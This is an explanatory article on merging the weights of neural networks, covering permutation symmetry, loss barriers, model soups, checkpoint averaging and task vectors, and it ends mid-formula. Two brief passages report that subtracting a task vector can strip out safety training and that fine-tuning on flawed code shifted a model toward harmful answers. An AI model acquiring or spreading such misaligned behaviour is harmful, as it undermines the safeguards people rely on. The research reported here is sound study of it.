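# Combining and transplanting the weights of separately trained neural networks of the same architecture

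## Why can two networks with the same architecture not simply exchange weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its architecture determines how many weights it has and how they combine with the input, and training sets their values. Two networks with the same architecture therefore store the same number of weights in the same layout, so anyone with both files can average them entry by entry, subtract one from the other, or copy part of one into the other. Merging means computing one set of weights from those of several such networks. The resulting network will load and run, but its output is often useless.

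Merging is attractive because it is cheaper than training a large model, which takes data, hardware and some skill. According to *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a merge can run on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and may require only a choice of mixing proportions. Crisostomi reports that roughly 30 percent of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released language models, are merges. But combining the weights at each position only makes sense if that position does the same job in both networks, and the file layout doesn't show whether it does.

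### What the weights do

The layers between a network's input and output consist of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its input weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant called the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's output weights set how much it contributes to the next layer.

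Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), works through the examples in small batches and in random order. Developers train large models in two stages. Pretraining on a large, general dataset produces a base model, and fine-tuning trains the base model further on a narrower task or behavior.

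Three operations on weights are common. Averaging takes the mean of several models' weights at each position; a "model soup" is such an average over models fine-tuned from the same base. Adding a difference means computing a task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights, and adding it to another model to try to transfer the new ability. Swapping a part replaces the weights at some positions in one network with those at the same positions in another. *ARM* (2026), a method for combining language-model agents, uses swapping to copy a few donor units into a chosen recipient, without changing any unit that matters for the recipient's other benchmarks.

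How likely each of the three is to work depends on how much training the models share. Models fine-tuned from the same base model share the most. Models fine-tuned from related base models, such as two successive releases where the later was developed from the earlier, share less. Networks that started from different random weights, or that separate teams pretrained, may share none.

### Two units that compute |x|

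A small example shows what goes wrong. Network A takes one number x and returns its absolute value, using two ReLU units without biases. Its input weights are (1, −1), so the first unit passes on x when x is positive and the second passes on −x when x is negative. Its output weights are (1, 1), so the network adds the two results, at least one of which is always zero. Network B has the same units in the other order, with input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (1, 1). It also computes |x|, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

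| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| A with B's first unit | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| A after fine-tuning | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| B plus A's task vector | (−1, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 | 6 |

Averaging destroys the function completely. The input weights cancel in both positions, neither unit receives anything, and the output is 0 for every x.

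If B's first unit replaces A's first unit, A has two units for negative numbers and none for positive ones. It then returns 0 at x = 2 and 4 at x = −2, but the correct output is 2 in both cases.

Now suppose fine-tuning makes A rise three times as steeply on the positive side by raising its first output weight from 1 to 3. The task vector is then +2 in that position and 0 everywhere else. In B, however, that position belongs to the unit for negative numbers, so adding the task vector makes the negative side steeper instead. B then outputs 2 at x = 2 and 6 at x = −2.

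Exchanging B's two units, along with their input and output weights, fixes all three problems. B still computes |x|, but its weights are now identical to A's. The average of the two networks is therefore A itself, the swap replaces a unit with an identical one, and the task vector produces the intended outputs of 6 at x = 2 and 2 at x = −2.

### The loss barrier

Linear interpolation between two models A and B, called the endpoints, gives the weights (1 − λ)A + λB as λ goes from 0 to 1. The average is the midpoint, λ = 1/2. For the two small networks, the interpolated input weights are (1 − 2λ, 2λ − 1), so the interpolated network returns |1 − 2λ| · |x|. Its output falls to half of |x| at λ = 1/4 and to zero at the midpoint, then rises back to |x| at λ = 1.

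The loss barrier puts a number on this. Writing L for the loss,

barrier(A, B) = max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ((1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)) ]

If the loss is the squared error on the inputs 2 and −2, it is 0 at both endpoints. At λ = ¼ the network returns 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1, and at λ = ½ it returns 0, a loss of 4, so the barrier is 4. Once B's units are in A's order, the two networks have identical weights and the barrier is 0. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero, where a "mode" is one of the many solutions that training can reach. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that the loss also tends to peak near the midpoint in real networks.

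The literature has two versions of the formula. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracted the mean of the two endpoint errors. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues proposed the version above in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), and it differs only when one endpoint is better than the other. If the endpoint losses are 0 and 1 and the loss climbs evenly between them, the older formula gives a barrier of 0.5 even though there is no hump, while the newer one gives 0.

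Measured barriers can be as bad as the toy example suggests. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of an untrained image classifier and trained each on the same data in a different random order. On the line between the trained copies, the error rose to the level of random guessing for every network they tried except the smallest. Starting from the same random weights is therefore not usually enough to prevent a barrier. Between networks with different random starts, Entezari and colleagues found a barrier of about 0.90 for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, which again corresponds to random guessing. They found a barrier of only 0.02 for a network with one wide hidden layer on the much easier task of reading handwritten digits. The size of the problem depends on the depth of the network and the difficulty of the task.

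### Why the order is arbitrary

Exchanging B's units is a function-preserving symmetry, which is a change of weights that leaves every output of the network the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and inputs x, where g is the change.

Reordering a hidden layer's units, along with their weights and biases, leaves the network's output unchanged because the layer passes on a sum with one term per unit, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this sum as Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with input weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ, output weights aⱼ and nonlinear function σ. In matrix form, a permutation P turns one layer's weights W into PW and its biases b into Pb, and the next layer's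 weights V into VPᵀ. Because σ acts on each unit separately, applying P before or after σ gives the same result, so P and Pᵀ cancel.

The n units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways, and the counts for successive layers multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the total at 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 units and at 10^55109 for ResNet50. Their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. Only the random seed determines which of these equivalent orderings a training run reaches, so two separate runs have practically no chance of reaching the same one. Weight matching algorithms search for a reordering that brings two networks into correspondence.

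ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Doubling a unit's input weight and halving its output weight doesn't change the network's output, since ReLU(2x)/2 = ReLU(x). But rescaling does affect the result of adding a task vector. If A's first unit has been rescaled to weights of 2 and ½, the task vector from before raises the output weight to 2.5, and the network returns 10 at x = 2 instead of 6. Entezari and colleagues nevertheless set rescaling aside. They argue that SGD tends toward weights of balanced size, so separate runs should arrive at similar scales, whereas every ordering of the units is equally likely. That is a reasonable assumption for simple ReLU networks. Other components have further symmetries, which Zhao and colleagues catalogue. In the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, any invertible matrix applied to one block of weights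 can cancel against its inverse in another, so the possible rearrangements form a continuum rather than a finite list.

### Interference and rejection

Merging can also fail when the models' units are already in the same order, and reordering cannot fix this. Suppose two people fine-tune A separately for different tasks. One raises the first output weight by 2, and the other lowers it by 2. Each task vector works when added to A alone, but the two sum to zero, so the merged model has neither ability.

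This is called interference, the loss of ability that occurs when several task vectors added to one base model disturb one another. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to two causes, the clash of signs just described and the dilution of important changes. Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly affect the result, and when a merge averages one of these changes with a change that another model depends on, the important change shrinks. If the second person's task vector had been 0 in that position, averaging the two would have left +1 where the first task needs +2, and the merged network would return 4 at x = 2 instead of 6. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the variance of the task vectors at each position as a measure of interference. Identical task vectors score zero, however large they are. The variance shows how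 much the task vectors differ, which is only a proxy for lost ability.

A transplanted part is rejected when it reads or writes signals in an arrangement the receiving network does not use, as happened to B's unit in A's slot. *CNT* (2026), a method for moving neurons between language models of the same architecture, compares possible donors by a "neuronal transfer rejection rate". It overwrites a random 10 percent of the recipient's weights with the donor's, repeats this with fresh random choices, and measures how far the recipient's predicted word probabilities shift on average. The rate rises whenever the output changes, so it does not distinguish between a donor whose signals are in the wrong places and one that learned something different in the same place.

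The possibility of rejection also limits what a failed transplant can prove. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes copying single blocks of one small language model into others trained on computer code. In 358 of 360 comparisons, copying did not detectably change the recipient's benchmark result. The paper does not conclude that single blocks carry nothing, because a copied block has to work with the recipient's coordinates and normalization statistics (the typical size and spread of its signals), which the block was not trained with.

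### Where real networks depart from the example

A and B contain the same two units, which is why one exchange makes them identical. Separately trained networks also differ in what they have learned. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) paired up the units of independently trained image classifiers so that the responses within each pair were as similar as possible. The typical correlation between partners was still only about 0.4, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Averaging such a pair blends two partly different features, and reordering the units cannot make those features the same.

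Networks can also divide the same work differently between layers. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that classify points in a square by whether the first coordinate is negative and the second positive. Both have two hidden layers of two units, and both classify every point correctly. One tests the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, while the other does the reverse. All four possible reorderings of their units leave a barrier. The example shows that equal behavior and a shared architecture do not guarantee that two networks can be merged, even with a perfect search over orderings. Because the weights were constructed deliberately, it does not show that SGD ever produces such a mismatch.

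*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that independently trained networks merged steadily better as they were made wider, until the merged network performed as well as the originals without any reordering of their units. For models of ordinary width, starting from a shared base is more practical. Crisostomi attributes the easier merging of fine-tuned models partly to pretraining, which fixes the configuration of their units before fine-tuning begins.

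## Why can models fine-tuned from the same start be averaged?

If early training determines what each hidden unit computes, two models that share that training should store what they learn later in matching places. To measure how much shared training this takes, Frankle and colleagues copied the classifier later, after k steps of training, then trained each copy with its own random data order and random image distortions. They computed the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies. For each k they averaged the results of nine pairs, and they counted a pair as linearly mode connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

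The earlier result, in which all but the smallest network failed, is the case k = 0. The table gives the earliest point in training at which the copies could separate and still end up connected.

| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 1,000 steps, 1.5% of the run |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps, 3% |
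| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 28 passes through the data, 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes, 20% |

Copies that separate before these points end up with a barrier between them. The figures are for error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 took longer to become stable, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any k the team tried.

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for a full-length run after the split, however late they split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs, so the pattern depends on the state of the network at the split rather than on the training time left after it.

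### Pretrained weights as the shared start

Fine-tuning two networks from the same weights repeats this experiment, except that the split comes very late and the data changes after it. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights with pairs trained from scratch. The new tasks used chest X-rays and several collections of images, from photographs to quick line drawings. The fine-tuned pairs generally had no barrier, and some points on the line between them did slightly better than either endpoint. The pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both networks began from the same random weights.

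The distance between two sets of weights is only a rough guide to whether a barrier separates them. On photographs, the distance was 193 for the fine-tuned pair and 815 for the pair trained from scratch. On X-rays, the distances were much closer, at 200 and 255, yet only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier. The X-ray pairs differed more clearly in what their layers compute. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the first block of layers scored 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.01 for the pair trained from scratch.

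Neyshabur and colleagues say the fine-tuned pairs share a "basin". They define a basin as a convex set of weights (one that contains the whole line between any two of its points) in which the loss is nearly constant and outside which it rises.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) extended the test to language tasks such as recognizing paraphrases, and found that fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model could still land in a few separate basins. Differences in unit order probably didn't cause this, because a weight matching algorithm left every unit in place. Models in different basins had learned different strategies, which became apparent when the test data differed from the training data.

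### Model soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data, and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. The uniform soup is the plain mean of all of them. The greedy soup takes more care:

1. Rank the models by their accuracy on held-out data, and start with the best.
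2. Average the next model in the ranking with those already in the soup.
3. Keep it if the accuracy of the average on the held-out data does not fall, and drop it otherwise.
4. Repeat until every model has had its turn.

On the held-out data, the result can never be worse than the best single model.

The main experiment used CLIP, a network pretrained on pairs of images and captions. The team fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, and the greedy recipe kept five of the resulting models. They tested the soups on ImageNet and on five "distribution shift" sets, which contain sketches, unusual viewpoints and other images unlike the training photographs. They compared the soups with ensembles, which run every member on each image and average the outputs.

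| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on the five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup beat the best single model on both measures. The uniform soup lost a little on ImageNet, because it included some poor models, but gained 3.6 points on the shifted sets. The greedy ensemble was the most accurate on ImageNet and did worse than either soup on the shifted sets. Running a soup takes the same compute as running one model, while running an ensemble of k models takes k times as much. However, ensembling, unlike souping, brings a classifier's confidence closer to how often it is right.

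The gains shrink when the single models are already very good. For ViT-G, a much larger image model, the greedy soup averaged 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions and reached 90.94 percent on ImageNet, a record at the time. The single model with the best held-out score reached 90.72. On the shifted sets, the soup scored 85.02 and the single model 84.38. For ALIGN, another model pretrained on images and text, a soup of five out of 12 models gained 0.5 points on ImageNet. Gains on text were less consistent. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BERT and T5 32 times for each of four classification tasks, and the greedy soup improved on the best single model by between 0 and 0.8 points.

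Averaging did harm when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was too high. At 10⁻⁴, CLIP models moved far from the base model and a high barrier separated them. Those models were also less accurate on their own, so the greedy recipe tended to reject them. Very low learning rates avoided this problem, but neither soups nor ensembles did especially well. Souping also helped less with a model pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is smaller and less varied than CLIP's data.

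### Why an average can beat its ingredients

The curvature of the loss explains most of these results. Let θ* be the weights at the bottom of a basin and δᵢ the displacement of model i from it. The slope of the loss is zero at the bottom, so for small displacements the loss is approximately

L(θ* + δᵢ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, a study from ByteDance, apply this expansion to an average of k models. With δ̄ for the mean displacement, their algebra rearranges to

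(mean loss of the k models) − (loss of their average) ≈ (1/2k) Σ (δᵢ − δ̄)ᵀH(δᵢ − δ̄)

If the loss curves upward in every direction in which the models differ, each term on the right is positive, so the averaged model has a lower loss than the mean loss of the original models. Li and colleagues emphasize displacements that point in opposing directions. These increase the gain, but the inequality holds without them.

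An averaged model can have a lower loss than the mean of its ingredients' losses and still be worse than the best ingredient. Suppose that the lowest loss is 0, at the origin, and that H is the identity matrix. Models at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a loss of 0.5, and their average, at (½, ½), has a loss of 0.25, which is lower than either. If the models are at (1, 0) and (3, 0) instead, their losses are 0.5 and 4.5. Their average, at (2, 0), has a loss of 2, which is below the mean of 2.5 but four times the better model's loss. A uniform soup can therefore be worse than its best member. The greedy recipe avoids this by leaving out the distant model.

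In the same idealized basin, if k models lie at equal distances from the minimum and in directions at right angles to one another, their average has 1/k of the excess loss of each. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. Averaging two models gained more over their mean accuracy when the angle between their displacements from the base model was closer to 90 degrees. Varying the learning rate, random seed or image distortions between runs produced larger angles.

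Outside a basin, the loss may curve downward along the line between two models. The terms on the right then turn negative, and the average has a higher loss than the two models have on average. The expansion can also stop applying. For the two networks that compute |x| with their units in opposite orders, the loss between A and the midpoint is 16λ², which curves upward as it would in a basin. Extended to B, that formula predicts a loss of 16, but the true loss there is 0 because the loss peaks sharply at the midpoint and then falls. Curvature measured at one endpoint therefore cannot show whether the other lies in the same basin, so it is necessary to test points between them.

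Wortsman and colleagues used a related approximation to compare a two-model soup with an ensemble of the same models mixed in the same proportions:

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½ λ(1 − λ) [ −L″(λ) + β² · E Var(Δf) ]

Here L″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line, Δf is the difference between the two models' raw outputs, and β is a scaling factor for those outputs. Upward curvature favors the soup. The variance of Δf, taken over the soup's predicted classes, always favors the ensemble, but it is small when the two models give similar outputs or the soup's predictions are confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences closely once the team excluded models trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

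### Averaging along a single training run

Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, share even more history than separately fine-tuned models. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea of averaging checkpoints to work by David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990.

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, revived weight averaging for neural networks as stochastic weight averaging. They took a trained or partly trained network and kept training it at a learning rate that was either constant or repeatedly lowered and reset. They saved the weights once per pass or cycle and averaged all the saved copies equally. Networks with batch normalization needed one extra pass through the data to recompute the normalization statistics. Ten more passes through ImageNet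 with this method improved ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

Their explanation is that SGD at a constant learning rate keeps overshooting, so it circles the edge of a region of good solutions without reaching the middle, where the average lies. The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss than an ordinary one but a lower test error. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to a small offset between the training and test loss landscapes, which raises the test error less in the middle of a wide region than at its edge.

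The usual way to stop the overshooting is to lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which is known as decay. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, a study from Ant Group, show that averaging imitates it. Each checkpoint is the starting weights θ₀ minus all the updates so far, so the plain average of four successive checkpoints is

¼(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) = θ₀ − (¾g₁ + ½g₂ + ¼g₃)

where gᵢ is the i-th update. Later updates count for less, as they would under a learning rate that falls in a straight line, and unequal weights on the checkpoints imitate other decay curves. The match is not exact, because under real decay the network would have passed through different weights and received different updates.

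### Averaging in the training of language models

The experiments up to 2022 dealt largely with image classifiers and are now mostly of historical interest. Since then, language-model developers have made averaging a routine part of pretraining. Its clearest benefit comes while the learning rate is still constant. When Li and colleagues averaged checkpoints of a ByteDance model with 100 billion weights, of which 10 billion are active at a time, its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval rose from 54.3 to 61.6. A smaller model's score rose from 31.1 to 36.6. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a run of 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), found that averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest single one across 12 benchmarks. NVIDIA tried three window lengths for each average and reported the best result, which somewhat overstates the gain.

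Whether averaging can replace decay seems to depend on how long the decay would have been. Tian and colleagues trained a 16-billion-weight model for a further 400 billion tokens, once with decay and once at a constant learning rate with averaging. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, against 62.67 with decay. NVIDIA reproduced such gains on a smaller model for windows of about 500 billion tokens, but found none at 1 or 1.5 trillion. In NVIDIA's main run, the advantage of averaging had largely disappeared by the end of a 5-trillion-token decay. The expansion explains this, since the checkpoints lie close together after a long decay and averaging has little left to cancel. Even so, NVIDIA chose an average over 500 billion tokens as its base model.

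Averaging also lets developers monitor a training run with little extra compute. A half-trained model's score is noisy and lower than it would be after learning-rate decay, so getting a reliable estimate without averaging requires a separate decay run. NVIDIA estimates that averaging instead could save about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16 percent of the pretraining compute. The Allen Institute for AI reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that such decay runs were too expensive for its 32-billion-weight model, so it averaged four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart.

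Other developers average checkpoints at the end of pretraining. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) combines the last six checkpoints, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the recent ones. According to the report, the average is consistently better than any of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), however, tested 22 averages against the checkpoint already selected, found small gains alongside small losses on the English measures, and kept the original checkpoint.

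Model soups made by averaging separate runs from one start also work for language models. For *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute ran the last stage of pretraining three times with the data in different orders. On all six data mixtures tested, the average equaled or beat the best single run. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes three runs of about 6 billion tokens each from one checkpoint, with different data orders and learning rates. Their plain average beat every run and the starting checkpoint on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) found that averaging selected checkpoints from several runs did better than the best average within one run. That fits the expansion, because the errors of separate runs can differ more in direction than those of checkpoints from a single run.

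Developers also average models after pretraining. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a reasoning model made by averaging three related checkpoints in proportions of 30, 30 and 40 percent. Its developers wanted to combine the gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, with the slightly better mathematics of a checkpoint trained only on worked examples. It is less clear whether an averaged base model gives later training a better start. Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of their averaged model persisted after fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues saw no consistent gain.

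Averaging checkpoints from a single run mainly fails when some of them come from too early in training. Li and colleagues found that, 204 billion tokens into training, averaging checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave worse results than the unmerged model, because the average included weights from a period of rapid change. Later in the run, the spacing made much less difference.

More elaborate merging methods do not always help either. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied TIES, a method designed for merging models with different skills, to 25 checkpoints of one run, and even its best configuration did worse than the last checkpoint alone. TIES discards small weight changes as noise, but along a single run, many small changes in a consistent direction are part of what the model has learned. A plain average preserves them.

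## What do adding and subtracting task vectors do?

A model soup pools several attempts at one task. Pooling models that learned different tasks is harder, because a plain average dilutes all of them. The average of T models fine-tuned from base weights θ₀ is θ₀ + (1/T)(τ₁ + … + τ_T), where τᵢ is the i-th task vector, so with eight tasks each model keeps only an eighth of its change. Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, frees the factor in front of the sum:

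θ_new = θ₀ + α(τ₁ + … + τ_T)

The user usually picks a single scaling coefficient α for all the task vectors by trying several values on held-out data, though each vector can have its own. A positive coefficient should add an ability, and a negative one should remove it.

### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification datasets, covering car models, textures, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and digits. When they added the task vectors in pairs, the combined models kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned for a single task. Adding all eight kept 91.2 percent. The eight-task result depends a good deal on the size of the model, which people often omit when they quote the figure. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, repeated the test on three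 versions of CLIP, and only the largest came close to 91.2 percent.

| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, mean of the eight tasks | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| All eight task vectors added | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Share of the specialists' accuracy kept | 76.5 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| One task vector subtracted, that task | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
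| ImageNet, before subtraction | 63.4 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet, after subtraction | 60.7 | 64.6 | 72.5 |

In the negation test, ImageNet is the control task, used to check that the model keeps its other abilities. Every model loses about three points there, partly because of the scoring rule. The experimenter picks the coefficient that causes the most forgetting while keeping at least 95 percent of the accuracy on the control task, which limits the loss in advance. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) applies the same rule to both CLIP and T5.

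Ilharco and colleagues also used negation to make a language model's text less toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. This suggests a small loss of fluency, though predicting encyclopedia articles is an indirect test of how well a model writes. Subtraction can just as readily remove behavior that developers want to keep, including behavior learned in safety training.

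Analogy combines the two operations. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, then τ_B − τ_A should resemble τ_D − τ_C, and three of the vectors give an estimate of the fourth. The original example concerned the sentiment of product reviews on Amazon and business reviews on Yelp. Suppose that labels exist only for Amazon. Fine-tuning on plain text from each site, without labels, gives two further vectors, and the estimate is

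τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

For T5 models of several sizes, the estimate was more accurate on the target site than the other site's sentiment model, but by no more than about two percentage points. A model that already classifies Amazon reviews well has little left to learn about Yelp reviews, so the experiment shows that analogies can help but not whether they can produce large gains.

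### A task vector as a sum of gradient steps

Why should adding differences in weights add abilities at all? Part of the answer lies in how fine-tuning produces a task vector. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient of the loss, multiplied by the learning rate η, and the task vector is the sum of these steps. After one step on a task's whole dataset it is simply −η∇L(θ₀). Adding the one-step vectors of several tasks therefore gives

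θ₀ − αη(∇L₁(θ₀) + … + ∇L_T(θ₀))

which is exactly where one step of joint training on all the tasks would arrive at a learning rate of αη. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove this and show that later steps open a gap of order η² between the two procedures. The gap arises because each specialist computes its later gradients at a point that the other tasks have had no part in choosing. According to Crisostomi, the procedures diverge whenever the loss curves differently for different tasks.

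A model with a single weight θ, starting at 0, shows how longer training can make adding task vectors work less well. Let task 1 have the loss 4.5(θ − 1)² and task 2 the loss 0.5(θ + 1)². Task 1's loss is lowest at θ = 1 and task 2's at θ = −1. Task 1's loss curves nine times as sharply, so the combined loss is lowest at θ = 0.8. One gradient step on each task with learning rate η = 0.1 gives the task vectors +0.9 and −0.1, which sum to 0.8, the joint optimum. Training on each task until convergence gives +1 and −1, which cancel for every value of the scaling coefficient α. The merged model then stays at θ = 0, where the combined loss is 5 instead of 1.8.

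*DisTaC* (2025) gives the general form of the task vector τ. The gradient is zero at the end of fine-tuning, so if g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the task's loss at the base model, then g + Hτ ≈ 0, and τ ≈ −H⁻¹g when H is invertible. Because the gradient is divided by the curvature, the task vector shows where the task's optimum lies but not how much the task would suffer from missing it, and joint training needs both pieces of information.

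In practice the early steps seem to dominate. Zhou and colleagues found on seven vision benchmarks that the first epoch (one pass through the data) contributed the largest share of the total gradient. The gradients of the first five epochs pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the first above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The theorem doesn't quite cover this experiment because it treats an epoch as a single step, while SGD takes many steps per epoch and optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradients. The bound on the gap is also proven only for plain feed-forward networks.

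*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides some related evidence. Nadaf fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion weights on code with security flaws and tracked its preference for harmful answers to unrelated questions. The direction of the first training step predicted how far that preference would move on each question over 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Much of this correlation arose because the preference was easier to shift on some questions than others, whatever the training data. The result is therefore stronger evidence that early steps matter than that they are specific to a task.

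Scaling a task vector by a small α also differs from fine-tuning with a lower learning rate. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that multiplying a task vector by α scales everything in it equally, including the effect of earlier steps on later gradients. Multiplying the learning rate by α multiplies that effect by α². In the one-weight example, two steps on task 1 at η = 0.1 move θ to 0.99, so halving the task vector gives 0.495. Two steps at half the learning rate move θ to about 0.70.

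### What one layer's task vector does to a new input

The gradient view explains why the sum of the vectors is a sensible direction to move in. It leaves open why one task's vector should spare another task's results. For that it helps to look inside a single linear layer, which turns an input x into an output y = Wx. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gxᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢxⱼ. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, add up the steps to get the layer's task vector:

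τ = −(η₁g₁x₁ᵀ + η₂g₂x₂ᵀ + …)

If the layer now receives some other input z, the task vector changes its output by

τz = −(η₁g₁(x₁·z) + η₂g₂(x₂·z) + …)

Each training step changes the layer's output for the new input only to the extent that this input overlaps with the one used in that step. For example, a single step with x = (1, 2), g = (3, −1) and η = 0.1 changes the output for x by (−1.5, 0.5), but doesn't change the output for z = (2, −1), because z is perpendicular to x. If photographs of cars and pictures of digits reach a layer as nearly perpendicular inputs, the digit vector will hardly change the layer's output for cars, whatever the model learned from the digits.

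In a deep network, changing earlier layers also changes the inputs to later ones, so the formula is exact only for one layer at a time. Son and colleagues found that layer inputs stayed close to the base model's during fine-tuning. They mainly wanted to transfer a task vector to another base model, which requires translating both x and g.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave this separation a name and a definition. Let Dᵢ be the set of inputs that belong to task i, and assume that these sets do not overlap. A model has weight disentanglement with respect to its task vectors if, for every input x and the coefficients in use,

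- f(x; θ₀ + Σαₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) when x is in Dᵢ
- f(x; θ₀ + Σαₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

Under this definition, the merged model treats a picture of a car as if only the car vector had been added. A model can meet the definition and still be bad at every task, because it requires only that the vectors act independently. The definition also suits image datasets better than a trait such as toxicity, which may appear in response to any prompt.

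To measure departures from it, they counted how often the merged model's predictions on each of two tasks differed from those of the model with only that task's vector added, and summed the results. For the smallest CLIP model, this error was low near the base model and rose when both coefficients went above 1. This fits the common experience that the best α is below 1.

Earlier work had suggested a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network responds to them linearly. Its output would then be

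f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

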